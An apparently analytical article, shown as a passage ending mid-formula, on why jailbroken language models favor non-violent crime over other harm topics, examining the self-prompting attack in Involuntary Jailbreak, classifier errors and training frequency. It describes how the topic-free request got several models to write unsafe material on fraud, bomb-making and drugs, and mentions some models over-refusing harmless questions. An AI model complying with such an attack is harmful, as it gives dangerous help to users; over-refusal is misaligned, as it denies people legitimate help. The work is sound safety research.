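# Why language models pick some harm topics and not others when no topic is named

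## What is being asked, and what are the possible answers?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about nearly any subject, and their developers train them to refuse requests for dangerous material. Sometimes that training fails on a request for unsafe material that names no topic. The models could then write about any harm, but most of what they write concerns a few topics, above all non-violent crime, and some topics hardly appear. Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2026) reported this pattern in *Involuntary Jailbreak*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They asked whether it comes from the models' internal reasoning, from how often such content appears in the text the models learned from, or from the unsafe material that exists in the world, but they did not test any of these explanations.

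A model's most frequent harm topic may be a sign of its disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how it acts. Whether it is depends a good deal on why the model picks that topic.

### How a model arrives at a topic

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. This process doesn't require a separate step in which the model chooses a topic. The topic takes shape as tokens accumulate, and one early word can fix it. After "counterfeit", for example, most of the probability is on continuations about fraud.

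So a topic choice is a draw from a distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, works this out exactly for a simpler case, the request for a random whole number. With a fixed prompt and no earlier conversation, the model defines a single probability for each possible answer. To get it, one multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and then multiplies by the probability that the model stops there. Ansari could do this for every answer because there were at most 100 of them. The probability of a harm topic is the same kind of quantity, summed over every text that belongs to the topic, and nobody can list all those texts. Researchers therefore sample many outputs and count. What they estimate is the topic share, the fraction of a model's unsafe outputs that falls under one topic *k*:

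$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{P(\text{unsafe and about } k \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the prompt, so each share is specific to a combination of model and prompt. Because the denominator counts only unsafe outputs, a topic can have a large share even when the model produces almost nothing unsafe. Guo and colleagues used an instruction to write several questions in one reply. After writing a question about fraud, a model may be more or less likely to write another, so ten questions from one reply are not ten independent draws.

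Language models ordinarily choose unevenly, even when asked to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, chose 42 in 78% of its answers. When the prompt ruled out 42 by name, the model chose 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a coin flip, it gave heads 85% of the time. Such a skew is not good evidence that the model cares about 42. The sampling program doesn't explain it either. Ansari found that a common setting, which discards the least likely tokens, added a median of only 0.035 to the distribution's distance from uniform, on a scale from 0 to nearly 1. The question is therefore why models favor these particular harm topics, since unevenness itself hardly needs a special explanation.

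### Training and refusal

Most of what a model can write about comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is a convenient example because its data, code and intermediate versions are all public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is only a question, the model may write an answer or another question.

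Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with suitable responses. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model produce answers and rewards those that pass a rule-based check. The border between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, because the Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into midtraining. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already seen the kind of material used in post-training, and a comparison between base and finished models has to allow for this.

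Language models learn to refuse requests they treat as unsafe largely through post-training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one method, in which the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a training pair, with the refusal as the chosen response and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. Post-training as a whole can greatly reduce unsafe responses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 models on *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of requests for testing refusal. The base model gave unsafe responses to 39.0% of the requests. That rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with preference training, and then fell partway back, to 3.9% in the final Instruct model.

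Refusal training matters for topic choice because its prompts are about particular harms. Where the data are public, one can count these prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the make-up of the Olmo 3 recipe, with about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. One of its safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. A collection like this may not cover all harms evenly.

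### Sorting outputs into topics

Researchers sort thousands of outputs by topic with a safety classifier rather than by hand. The classifier is a model that labels text safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe text to a category from a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harm topics. *Involuntary Jailbreak* uses the taxonomy of Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta. Its 14 topics range from violent crimes to elections.

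Classifiers make mistakes, and a classifier that over-flags one subject can make that subject's share look larger than it is. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an older tool, Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity but does not sort it by type of crime. Their own judgements agreed with its scores for 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of model-written texts. They also cite research showing that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity.

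The choice of categories affects the result even more. *ARMOR* (2025) includes fraud, burglary, robbery, arson, drug trafficking, unlicensed firearms and hacking under "non-violent crimes". SORRY-Bench splits much of this category into separate classes for property crimes, financial crimes and the illegal manufacture of drugs and weapons. The same outputs could therefore show one dominant topic under the broad category and several middling ones under the narrow categories. The lists also classify some harms differently. Human trafficking is a sex crime in *ARMOR*, a violent crime in SORRY-Bench, and a non-violent crime in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a list from an industry consortium. Non-violent crime thus comes first partly because of how the categories are defined.

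### Degrees of "unprompted"

In the research, "unprompted" covers at least three conditions, which give a model very different amounts of information.

The simplest prompt is an empty input. Gehman and colleagues gave five models only the marker for the start of a text and generated 10,000 passages from each. Every model produced some toxic text within 100 passages. With an empty input, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a 0.33 chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25. Harmless sentence openings raised that chance to 0.48, and toxic ones raised it to 0.88. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, also examined unprompted text and found low toxicity that did not increase with model size.

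It is hard to give a chat model a truly empty prompt, because chat models expect a chat template, the fixed markers around user and assistant turns that identify the text as a conversation. *Magpie* (2024) supplies only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model then writes the user's request itself. This input contains no words, but it still places the text in a conversation with an assistant, and people ask assistants for some things far more than for others.

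An opening phrase that names no subject gives the model slightly more to go on. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 such openings, including "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They fed these to 16 models without a chat template and collected 256,000 texts. The most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, whereas the most common subject for Meta's Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. The style of the opening also mattered. Phrases that resembled an article's first line led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more about mathematics and programming. When Kwon and Zou restored the template, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss.

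A request for unsafe questions that names no topic, the condition behind the 2025 finding, steers the model much more strongly than either of these. Guo and colleagues are right that their instruction has no specific target, but it still requires questions with answers, and the questions must be ones a model would typically reject. Only the subject is left open. This wording could matter a great deal, because a model that follows it has to produce text resembling what models refuse, and the most likely such text may be a stock example of a refused question. Measuring what a model writes from an empty start is different from measuring what it offers as an example of the forbidden, so applying a result from one condition to the other requires further argument.

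### Four claims that could be false

According to the *pretraining frequency* explanation, topic shares track how often each topic occurs in the training text. This explanation fails if a harm that is common in that text hardly appears in the outputs, or if a rare one dominates them. Researchers can check this at least roughly, since *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports a large-scale classification of harmful web pages in pretraining datasets. They need to count the text the model actually trained on, because developers can remove or rephrase harmful content beforehand, and the raw web and the training text may therefore differ most on these topics. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) study this kind of intervention in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Gehman and colleagues provide some support for the general idea. They found higher toxicity in GPT-1, whose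 training books also scored high, and lower toxicity in a model set to write in the manner of Wikipedia. However, their evidence concerns how much toxic text a model writes, not how that text divides among topics.

According to the *real-world* explanation, the shares track how common each harm is outside the model. This is a natural guess, since non-violent offences far outnumber violent ones, as *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) notes from US Department of Justice figures. But a language model learns about crime only through text, so this explanation differs from the frequency explanation only when how often a harm happens doesn't match how often people write about it. This mismatch is called reporting bias. If newspapers cover murder far more than shoplifting, the real-world explanation predicts that the shares will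 still follow police records. If they follow the newspapers instead, the explanation is false as a separate claim, even though real events influenced what people wrote.

*Internal reasoning* is the hardest of the four answers to define. It is trivially true in the sense that every output results from computation inside the model. The narrower claim worth testing is that the model contains some evaluation of the topics, or some preference among them, that affects the shares beyond the effect of familiarity. If so, changing that evaluation should change the shares even when the training counts stay the same. If the counts fully predict the shares, the evaluation isn't needed to explain them. Asking a model why it picked a topic won't settle the question, because its reply is also sampled text.

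*Post-training* is another possible answer, though Guo and colleagues did not list it. On this account, each harm topic's share tracks what developers taught the model to refuse. The systems Guo and colleagues highlight, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, are post-trained assistants, and post-training is known to change choices unrelated to safety. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made the choice of a "random" number less uniform in every pair. In the most extreme pair, the base model chose almost evenly among 30 numbers, while the tuned model almost always chose 17. The favoured number differed between models, and the base model did not predict it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a tuned model also covered far fewer topics than its base model over 50 completions of each of eight open-ended prompts.

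The post-training explanation, however, could predict either of two opposite effects, and it needs to specify which. Refusal training might suppress the topics it covers most, so that they disappear from the outputs. Or it might make those topics more likely, because a model trying to produce a "typically refused" question picks whatever was most common in its safety data. An explanation that fits both results doesn't explain either. A base model that already produced the topics in the same proportions under a comparable prompt would be evidence against both versions.

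Several of the explanations can hold at once, and their effects can multiply. If fraud were four times as common as self-harm in the training text, and refusal training let self-harm through at a tenth of the rate of fraud, the outputs would favour fraud by forty to one. The causes also affect each other, since events shape what people write and the people who assemble safety data choose harms they have read about. Non-violent crime ranking first is weak evidence for any single explanation, because the category is broad and its offences are common in life and may well be common in text too. Topics for which the explanations predict different results are better evidence, such as a harm that people write about constantly but that seldom happens, or one that is scarce in web text and frequent in safety data.

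## Which harm topics did models choose, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The finding that models choose non-violent crime most often rests on one set of bar charts in *Involuntary Jailbreak*. Guo, Li and Kankanhalli asked models to make up and answer questions that a model would normally refuse, without naming a topic. They sent each model the request 100 times and asked for ten such questions each time, so a model that always complied would write 1,000 questions with answers. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, then assigned each answer it flagged as unsafe to one of 14 topics: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice (medical or legal, for example), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse (misuse of a tool that lets a model run programs).

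Non-violent crime was the most common topic for every model, by such a wide margin that Guo and colleagues cut its bar short in the charts and printed the number above it. Indiscriminate weapons, meaning weapons that can kill many people at once, came second. The charts looked much alike for different developers' models, such as Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, and for successive versions of one model, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Google's Gemini models covered a wider range of topics than the rest. Guo and colleagues judged all this by eye and give no statistic for how similar two charts are.

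These counts come from the August 2025 preprint of *Involuntary Jailbreak*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in 2026 with a new subtitle, *On Self-Prompting Attacks*. Its abstract makes a somewhat stronger claim, that the request works on "almost all leading LLMs tested" rather than "the majority". Both abstracts name Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, all released between March and August 2025, and later models may well choose different topics.

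The agreement between developers comes from models that went along with the request. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted it, though they often refused harmless questions too. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout wrote only harmless questions, which Guo and colleagues attribute to weak instruction-following. The charts therefore describe models that could follow a complicated instruction and did, and give little evidence of what a more cautious or a weaker model would choose.

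The paper also includes one randomly chosen unsafe example from each of five models: money laundering (Claude Opus 4.1), bomb-making (Grok 4), methamphetamine (GPT-4.1), phishing emails (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi (DeepSeek R1). Five examples are very few, but these are ordinary choices that a person might well make if asked to name something a chatbot won't help with.

### From a chosen topic to a counted output

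It isn't entirely clear what the bars count. The text of *Involuntary Jailbreak* describes them as the topics of the questions each model generated, but the caption describes them as the topics of the unsafe responses. The two counts would differ if, for example, a model wrote a question about self-harm and answered it with a helpline number. That exchange would count as a generated question but not as an unsafe response. The caption is probably accurate, because *Involuntary Jailbreak* uses Llama Guard 4 on the grounds that that model assigns a topic to each unsafe output.

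If so, three things have to happen before an output adds to a topic's bar. The model has to choose the topic. It has to answer the question in substance instead of refusing. And the classifier has to flag the answer as unsafe and file it under that topic. Write $c_k$ for the chance that the model chooses topic $k$, $a_k$ for the chance that it answers a question on that topic, and $f_k$ for the chance that the classifier flags such an answer and files it correctly. By the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, a question ends up in bar $k$ with probability $c_k a_k f_k$. This leaves out answers that the classifier files there by mistake. The topic share is then

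$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{c_k\, a_k\, f_k}{\sum_j c_j\, a_j\, f_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the topics.

A made-up example shows how much the last two factors can matter. A model chooses fraud and self-harm equally often, writing 500 questions on each. It answers 90% of the fraud questions and 10% of the self-harm questions, which leaves 450 fraud answers and 50 self-harm answers. The classifier flags and correctly files 95% of the fraud answers and 60% of the self-harm answers. About 428 outputs therefore count as fraud and 30 as self-harm, or about 93% and 7% of the total. Someone who saw only these shares would wrongly conclude that the model strongly prefers fraud.

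The ratio of two topics' shares is the product of three ratios, here 1 × 9 × 1.58, or about 14 to 1. Many other combinations give the same result. For example, a model that chose fraud 14 times as often and then treated both topics alike would produce the same chart. All the explanations of topic choice are about $c_k$, which the chart alone doesn't give. Finding $c_k$ would require a count of all the questions the model wrote, including those it declined to answer.

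Even so, the published totals limit how much the later factors could have distorted the counts. Guo and colleagues report that 94 of GPT-4.1's 100 attempts gave at least one unsafe output, with an average of 9.07. The two numbers multiply to 853, which is GPT-4.1's total, so the average must be over the 94 successful attempts. Those attempts had room for 940 questions, so only 87 are missing from the count. Self-harm had a count of 1, so even if every missing question had been about self-harm, which is unlikely, it would have been at most 88 of 940 choices, or about 9%. The same arithmetic for Grok 4 (93 successful attempts and 752 unsafe outputs) shows that elections, which had a count of zero, were at most 19% of its choices. These limits are loose, and they ignore filing errors and the few attempts that produced nothing unsafe, but they don't depend on any assumption about how often the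 model refuses on each topic.

Another comparison suggests that the losses were small for some models. Each model was asked to mark which of its questions deserved a refusal. For Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5, the number of marked questions was close to the number of responses that Llama Guard 4 classified as unsafe. If a model had regularly picked a topic and then declined to write about it, the number of marked questions would have been clearly larger.

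### What happened when the request named a topic

Guo and colleagues wondered whether a model that almost never produces a topic is in fact safer on that topic. They took three models and, for each, picked at random a topic from among those that had hardly appeared. They then repeated the request with that topic named. The test was smaller, ten attempts of ten questions. (The text speaks of 1,000 and 100 attempts, but the table makes it clear that these are numbers of questions.)

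| Model | Scarce topic | Unsafe outputs from 1,000 questions, no topic named | Of these, on the scarce topic | Unsafe outputs from 100 questions, topic named | Of these, on the scarce topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Self-harm | 853 | 1 | 69 | 67 |
| Grok 4 | Elections | 752 | 0 | 94 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Sex crimes | 601 | 0 | 57 | 27 |

All three models wrote unsafe material on the neglected topic as soon as the request named it, so its scarcity in the earlier outputs did not mean they were unable to write about it. A developer who concluded from Grok 4's first set of outputs that the model was safe on elections would have been wrong.

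The test also gives a rough measurement of the factors that the chart combined. When the request names the topic, the model no longer has to choose it, so $c_k$ is close to 1, which leaves $a_k f_k$, the chance that the model answers and the classifier counts the answer. That chance was about 0.67 for GPT-4.1 on self-harm, 0.77 for Grok 4 on elections and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.1 on sex crimes.

If the models had chosen evenly among the 14 topics when nobody named one, each topic would have received about 71 of the 1,000 questions. At the rates just given, GPT-4.1 would have produced about 48 outputs on self-harm, Grok 4 about 55 on elections and Claude Opus 4.1 about 19 on sex crimes. The actual counts were 1, 0 and 0. Refusals and classifier misses at these rates are far too few to explain counts this low, so the models must have chosen these topics very rarely. GPT-4.1 chose self-harm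 for an estimated 1 in 1,000 questions divided by 0.67, or roughly one question in 670.

This argument assumes that the rates carry over from one condition to the other, and they may not. An explicit instruction to write about self-harm could make a model more willing to do so, or less willing by drawing attention to the subject. The totals in the table suggest that the effect differed between models. Unsafe outputs fell from 85% of questions to 69% for GPT-4.1, rose from 75% to 94% for Grok 4, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.1. But Grok 4 could still have chosen topics evenly only if it answered election questions most of the time when told to write them and almost never when it thought of them itself, which seems far-fetched.

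Grok 4 provides the clearest evidence of the three. It produced more unsafe outputs per question when confined to elections than when it could choose any topic, so difficulty writing about elections doesn't explain their absence from the first set of outputs. The cause acted before the model had a question to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 is a less clear case, because its rate of 0.27 is also consistent with a good deal of refusal.

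Guo and colleagues didn't name non-violent crime in the same way, so there is no figure for how often these models answer questions on the topic they chose most often when someone else picks it. They tried each scarce topic on only one model, so the 0.27 could be due to the topic, sex crimes, or to the model, Claude Opus 4.1. The sample is also small, at 100 questions from ten replies. In an appendix, they named biotechnology for two further models and printed some of the resulting questions but not the answers. They claim that this method could list "all" the unsafe questions in that area, but a sample of questions can't establish that.

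The test also doesn't show why a model chooses some topics less often than others. A model might rarely choose elections, making $c_k$ small, either because few web pages present elections as a forbidden subject or because its refusal training hardly mentioned them.

### Errors in the filing

When the request named sex crimes, Llama Guard 4 filed only 27 of Claude Opus 4.1's 57 unsafe outputs under that topic. The model may have strayed from the topic, the classifier may have made mistakes, or the outputs may have fit more than one topic, since the taxonomy has separate topics for child exploitation and sexual content. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the request named elections, 17 of Grok 4's 94 outputs were filed under other topics, possibly because some fit more than one. For example, a question about tampering with voting machines is about both elections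 and hacking.

Guo and colleagues chose Llama Guard 4 partly because, in preliminary experiments, its judgments agreed closely with those of humans and of GPT-4.1. That agreement is a reason to trust the overall number of unsafe outputs, but it gives little reason to trust the number in a small category. If elections made up 1% of the outputs, a classifier that missed all of them could still be right 99% of the time. Judging the category counts requires the error rate for each category, which the paper doesn't report.

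With those rates one could correct the counts. Let $t_j$ be the true number of unsafe outputs on topic $j$, and $M_{jk}$ the fraction of them that the classifier files under $k$. Then the number that appears in bar $k$ is

$$o_k = \sum_j t_j\, M_{jk}$$

People would label a few hundred outputs from each topic by hand, estimate $M$ from them, and solve for the true counts. The sample needs to include outputs that the classifier passed as safe, because some of them may be harmful outputs it missed. Errors on a large category can also noticeably inflate the count for a small one. If there are 700 outputs on non-violent crime and the classifier misfiles 2% of them under privacy, the privacy count rises by 14.

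Random misfiling could reduce a handful of outputs to a count of zero, but not the 55 or 19 that an even choice among topics would have given. On the worst reading of the table, every output outside the named topic was a filing error, which would mean that the classifier misfiles 18% of Grok 4's election outputs and 53% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs on sex crimes. At those rates, if Grok 4 had written just two unsafe answers about elections in the first experiment, the chance that both were misfiled would be about 3%. For Claude Opus 4.1, the chance that five outputs on sex crimes were all misfiled would be about 4%.

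Systematic misclassification is more of a worry. When a model writes its own question about elections, it may tend to choose fraud or hacking, and the classifier may always label such questions as non-violent crime. The zero count for elections would then be partly due to labeling. Someone reading the outputs would notice this quickly but could not tell from the bar chart alone.

### How much of the lead comes from a broad category?

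The count for "non-violent crimes" depends partly on how broad the category is. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list of 15 categories and 57 subcategories, which divides what Llama Guard 4 would mostly call non-violent crime into fraud and deception, illicit activity, and cyber offence. Of the five printed examples, four (money laundering, methamphetamine, phishing and Wi-Fi intrusion) fit under non-violent crime, and one is about a bomb. In the finer list, money laundering and methamphetamine are illicit activity, phishing is fraud, Wi-Fi intrusion is a cyber offence, and the bomb belongs with weapons. The same five outputs therefore go from a four-to-one split to two in one category and one in each of three others.

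The finer list also gives a rough idea of how much a category's breadth could affect the counts. The three categories contain 17 of the 57 subcategories, and self-harm contains three. A model that picked evenly among the 57 would write about non-violent crime in 30% of cases and about self-harm in 5%, a ratio of nearly six to one, without preferring crime to self-harm. These figures are only illustrative, because some of the 17, such as spam and academic dishonesty, aren't always crimes, and nobody has shown that harm naturally divides into 57 equal parts.

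The breadth of a category explains only part of why the leading topic was chosen so often, though, and very little of why others were neglected. If GPT-4.1 had chosen evenly among the 57, it would have produced about 45 outputs on self-harm out of 853, but it produced 1.

Breadth also doesn't explain why indiscriminate weapons came second, ahead of violent crimes, hate and privacy, which are all broader categories. Its nearest equivalents in the finer list are two of the 57 subcategories, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for explosives. If models chose evenly among the subcategories, these two would account for about 3.5% of outputs. An explanation of topic choice needs to account for both weapons and non-violent crime, but the weapons result may be the better clue because it is harder to explain.

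### Ten questions in one reply

The ten questions in one reply aren't independent draws, and how much this matters depends on which number one is looking at.

None of Grok 4's 752 outputs were about elections, but the true share of election outputs could still be above zero. If that share is $p$ and the outputs are independent draws, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{752}$. This chance is about 5% when $p$ is 0.4% and lower when $p$ is larger, so the true share is probably below 0.4%.

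Now suppose that the questions in one reply all go together, so that each attempt amounts to a single draw. There were 100 attempts, and the bound becomes the $p$ for which $(1-p)^{100}$ equals 5%, which is about 3%. (Strictly, only 93 attempts produced anything unsafe, and this moves the bound to 3.2%.) The truth is presumably somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size,

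$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $m$ the number in each reply and $\rho$ the correlation between outputs in the same reply. With about eight unsafe outputs per reply and a correlation of 0.2, Grok 4's 752 outputs are worth about 311 independent ones, and the bound is about 1%. The 0.2 is only a guess. Anyone with the raw outputs could calculate the real value in a few minutes.

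The correlation might be negative. A model writing a list tends to avoid repetition, so after covering fraud, drugs and hacking it may turn to a different kind of topic. A list of ten would then be more likely to include a rare topic than ten separate requests. That would make the zeros more striking, such as the absence of elections from all 93 of Grok 4's successful lists. Non-violent crime could still lead because the category is broad enough for a list to include laundering, phishing and burglary, and seem varied, while staying within it.

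The dependence hardly matters for non-violent crime, the leading topic. If a topic's true share were 70% and each of 93 replies counted as one draw, the estimate would still be accurate to within about nine percentage points, which is too small an error to change the conclusion.

Guo and colleagues introduce the topic analysis to find out whether the models keep generating the same questions, but the charts can't show this. A tall bar for crime could come from 600 different questions or from one question about money laundering, slightly reworded in every reply. The first would mean that the model tends to choose a broad area, and the second that it has a few stock questions. Counting distinct questions would distinguish the two cases.

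### Choice within a category

Ma and colleagues' study is newer and much larger, with 80,539 outputs from 23 models in 13 families, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6. They gave each model a task within an assigned harm category and let the model choose the scenario. The main comparison tested every model on 15 subcategories, one from each category. They also tested nine of the models on all 57 subcategories.

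The researchers assigned the categories, so the category totals can't be compared with the topic shares in *Involuntary Jailbreak*. Hate and discrimination has the most outputs, 9,767, and intellectual property the fewest, 3,547. Most of this difference probably comes from some very long runs the researchers did on one kind of hate speech, one of which produced more than 5,000 outputs, so it shouldn't be read as a preference for hate. The study is evidence about what a model picks within an assigned category.

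It does support the topic-naming test, however. All 23 models produced harmful material in all 15 categories when the task required it. Guo and colleagues had shown this for only three pairs of an older model and a topic, and those pairs might have been unusual.

The material varied in how harmful it was. Ma and colleagues scored it from 0 to 1 by averaging an automatic grade and the rate at which a judge model picked it as more harmful than other models' outputs. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on help with attacking other models' safeguards and 0.35 on copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanizing language. The two parts of the score correlate only moderately (0.41), so small differences mean little, but these are large. They don't contradict the earlier finding that model families choose similar topics, because two models can pick fraud equally often and still differ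 a great deal in how dangerous their answers are. If anything, they are a reason for caution about the middle factor in the decomposition, since a model that gives weak answers on a topic will have fewer of them flagged.

Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash produce over 5,000 outputs within one subcategory, hate speech against protected groups, and sorted them into topics with a program that groups similar texts. New topics appeared quickly at first but more or less stopped after about 3,000 outputs, and later outputs mostly recombined old themes. Two other models showed the same pattern. No single model produced more than half of the topics found across all 23 models.

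The plateau occurred even though the procedure pushed the models towards variety. It recorded what each model had already covered, forbade the model to reuse its own category labels, and reminded it to move on when a new output was too similar to an old one. So the plateau didn't occur simply because nobody asked the models for anything new.

Ma and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash had run out of things it could write. They had GPT-5.5 propose 100 topics in the same subcategory that weren't already covered, then named these topics one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid outputs for all 100. They conclude that the plateau is a limit of the elicitation (the procedure used to bring out the behavior) and not of the model's knowledge. That seems right, at least for this one subcategory and model. "Valid" means only that the outputs passed an automatic check, and some of the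 new topics may have been closer to the old ones than their labels suggest. But since all 100 succeeded, the conclusion would hold even if many of them had these problems.

This closely resembles the topic-naming test: in both cases a model leaves some topics out, then covers them without difficulty once somebody names them. For the 100 missing varieties of hate speech, the more natural explanation is that a model left to itself keeps to a limited stock of themes. GPT-4.1 could be avoiding self-harm because its developer treated it as especially sensitive, but that explanation is much less plausible for varieties of hate speech when the model has already written thousands of examples of others. If models keep to a limited stock of themes within a category, the same habit may partly explain which categories they choose, and a topic could be missing without the model specifically avoiding it.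 This is an argument by analogy, and it would be stronger if someone had run the long experiment with no category assigned.

More capable models tended to produce more diverse output. Ma and colleagues gave each model a diversity score, which combines variety of wording, variety of meaning and the fraction of topics reached. This score had a 0.55 correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Harmfulness had a weaker correlation with the ratings, 0.35, which could be chance (p = 0.149). In the Qwen 3.5 family, diversity rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest, though not at every step. A comparison of topic shares between a small model and a large one would have to account for size, since the small one may cover fewer topics merely because it is small.

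### Do different models make the same choices?

Ma and colleagues also measured how similar the models' outputs were, two models at a time, using a statistic called MAUVE. Researchers originally designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. To compute it, a program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then groups the embeddings from both models into clusters and records what fraction of each model's texts is in each cluster, which gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$.

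The next step is to compare each distribution with blends of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the first puts weight where the second has little. Each blend gives one point on a curve,

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

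where $c$ is a fixed constant, and MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two models spread their texts over the clusters identically and close to 0 if they share no clusters.

DeepSeek models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6, which come from three different developers, had scores of 0.50 to 0.66 with one another. In an idealized case, these scores correspond to an overlap of roughly 80% to 86%, not 50% to 66%. Suppose two models put 80% of their texts into the same clusters in the same proportions, and the other 20% into clusters where the other model has none. $P$, $Q$ and the blend are equal on the shared clusters, so only the remaining 20% contributes, and the divergences are $-0.2\ln(1-\lambda)$ and $-0.2\ln\lambda$. With the customary $c = 5$, the points are $(1-\lambda, \lambda)$, which form a straight line with an area of 0.5 under it. If only half of their texts were in shared clusters,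 the score would be about 0.09.

Capable models resembled each other across developers, and models from the same family tended to be more alike than models from different families. Ma and colleagues conclude from these two patterns that what a model writes reflects both its capability and where its training came from.

The second half of this is better supported than the first. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are all capable, but they all come from Chinese developers, who may use similar training text or train on the outputs of the same other models. This makes capability and provenance hard to separate. Provenance also covers everything from the pretraining text to the last round of safety training, so similar choices among related models don't favor any one explanation of topic choice over the others.

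It is also uncertain whether the resemblance is about topics, because an embedding picks up style as well as subject, and the models differed in style. In harassment outputs, Grok's insults were more sexual and relied more on slurs, while GLM and Gemma tended to use belittling judgments and comparisons with rubbish. Two models could choose the same target and scenario and still end up in different clusters. All the models also worked on the same assigned subcategories, which makes some overlap inevitable. A cleaner test would remove the style before comparing topics, for instance by reducing each output to a one-line description of its subject and embedding that.

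## Does the choice follow the frequency of topics in pretraining text?

Frequency is a natural first guess because pretraining pushes a model to reproduce it. At each position in the training text, the model's loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that token $w$ follows context $c$ a fraction $p(w\mid c)$ of the time, and that the model gives it probability $q(w\mid c)$. The average loss after that context is

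$$-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,\log q(w\mid c)$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. If "fraud" follows "credit card" 3% of the time, the best prediction is 3%. A base model that had learned this perfectly and started from an empty input would write about each topic as often as its training text does.

In *Involuntary Jailbreak*, however, the models started from a long instruction to write questions that a model would normally refuse. What matters for that input is the mix of topics in texts that continue in a similar way, which may differ a lot from the mix on the web as a whole. Bayes' rule separates the two. For topics $k$ and $j$,

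$$\frac{P(k\mid c)}{P(j\mid c)} = \frac{P(k)}{P(j)}\times\frac{P(c\mid k)}{P(c\mid j)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the topics are overall, and the second compares how typical the context is of text about each one. Pages about spiders are a tiny part of the web, but spiders appear in most lists of common phobias. Fraud could likewise be a modest part of web text and still dominate text that looks like a list of forbidden questions.

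The claim that topic choice follows frequency can refer to raw frequency or to frequency given the context. Researchers have measured raw frequency, but the loss function gives a reason to expect topic choice to follow only frequency given the context. That reason applies only to pretraining, because the later training stages reward particular answers and don't aim to copy the proportions of a text.

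### How much raw frequency weighs in a prediction

A model relies on raw frequency mainly when the context tells it little, as Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance*. A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token. Liu and colleagues found a single direction in the space of these vectors that, on its own, yields roughly the frequency of each token in ordinary text. The further a model's vector extends along this direction, the more its prediction depends on frequency:

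$$P(w\mid c)\;\propto\;P(w)^{\lambda}\,L_c(w)$$

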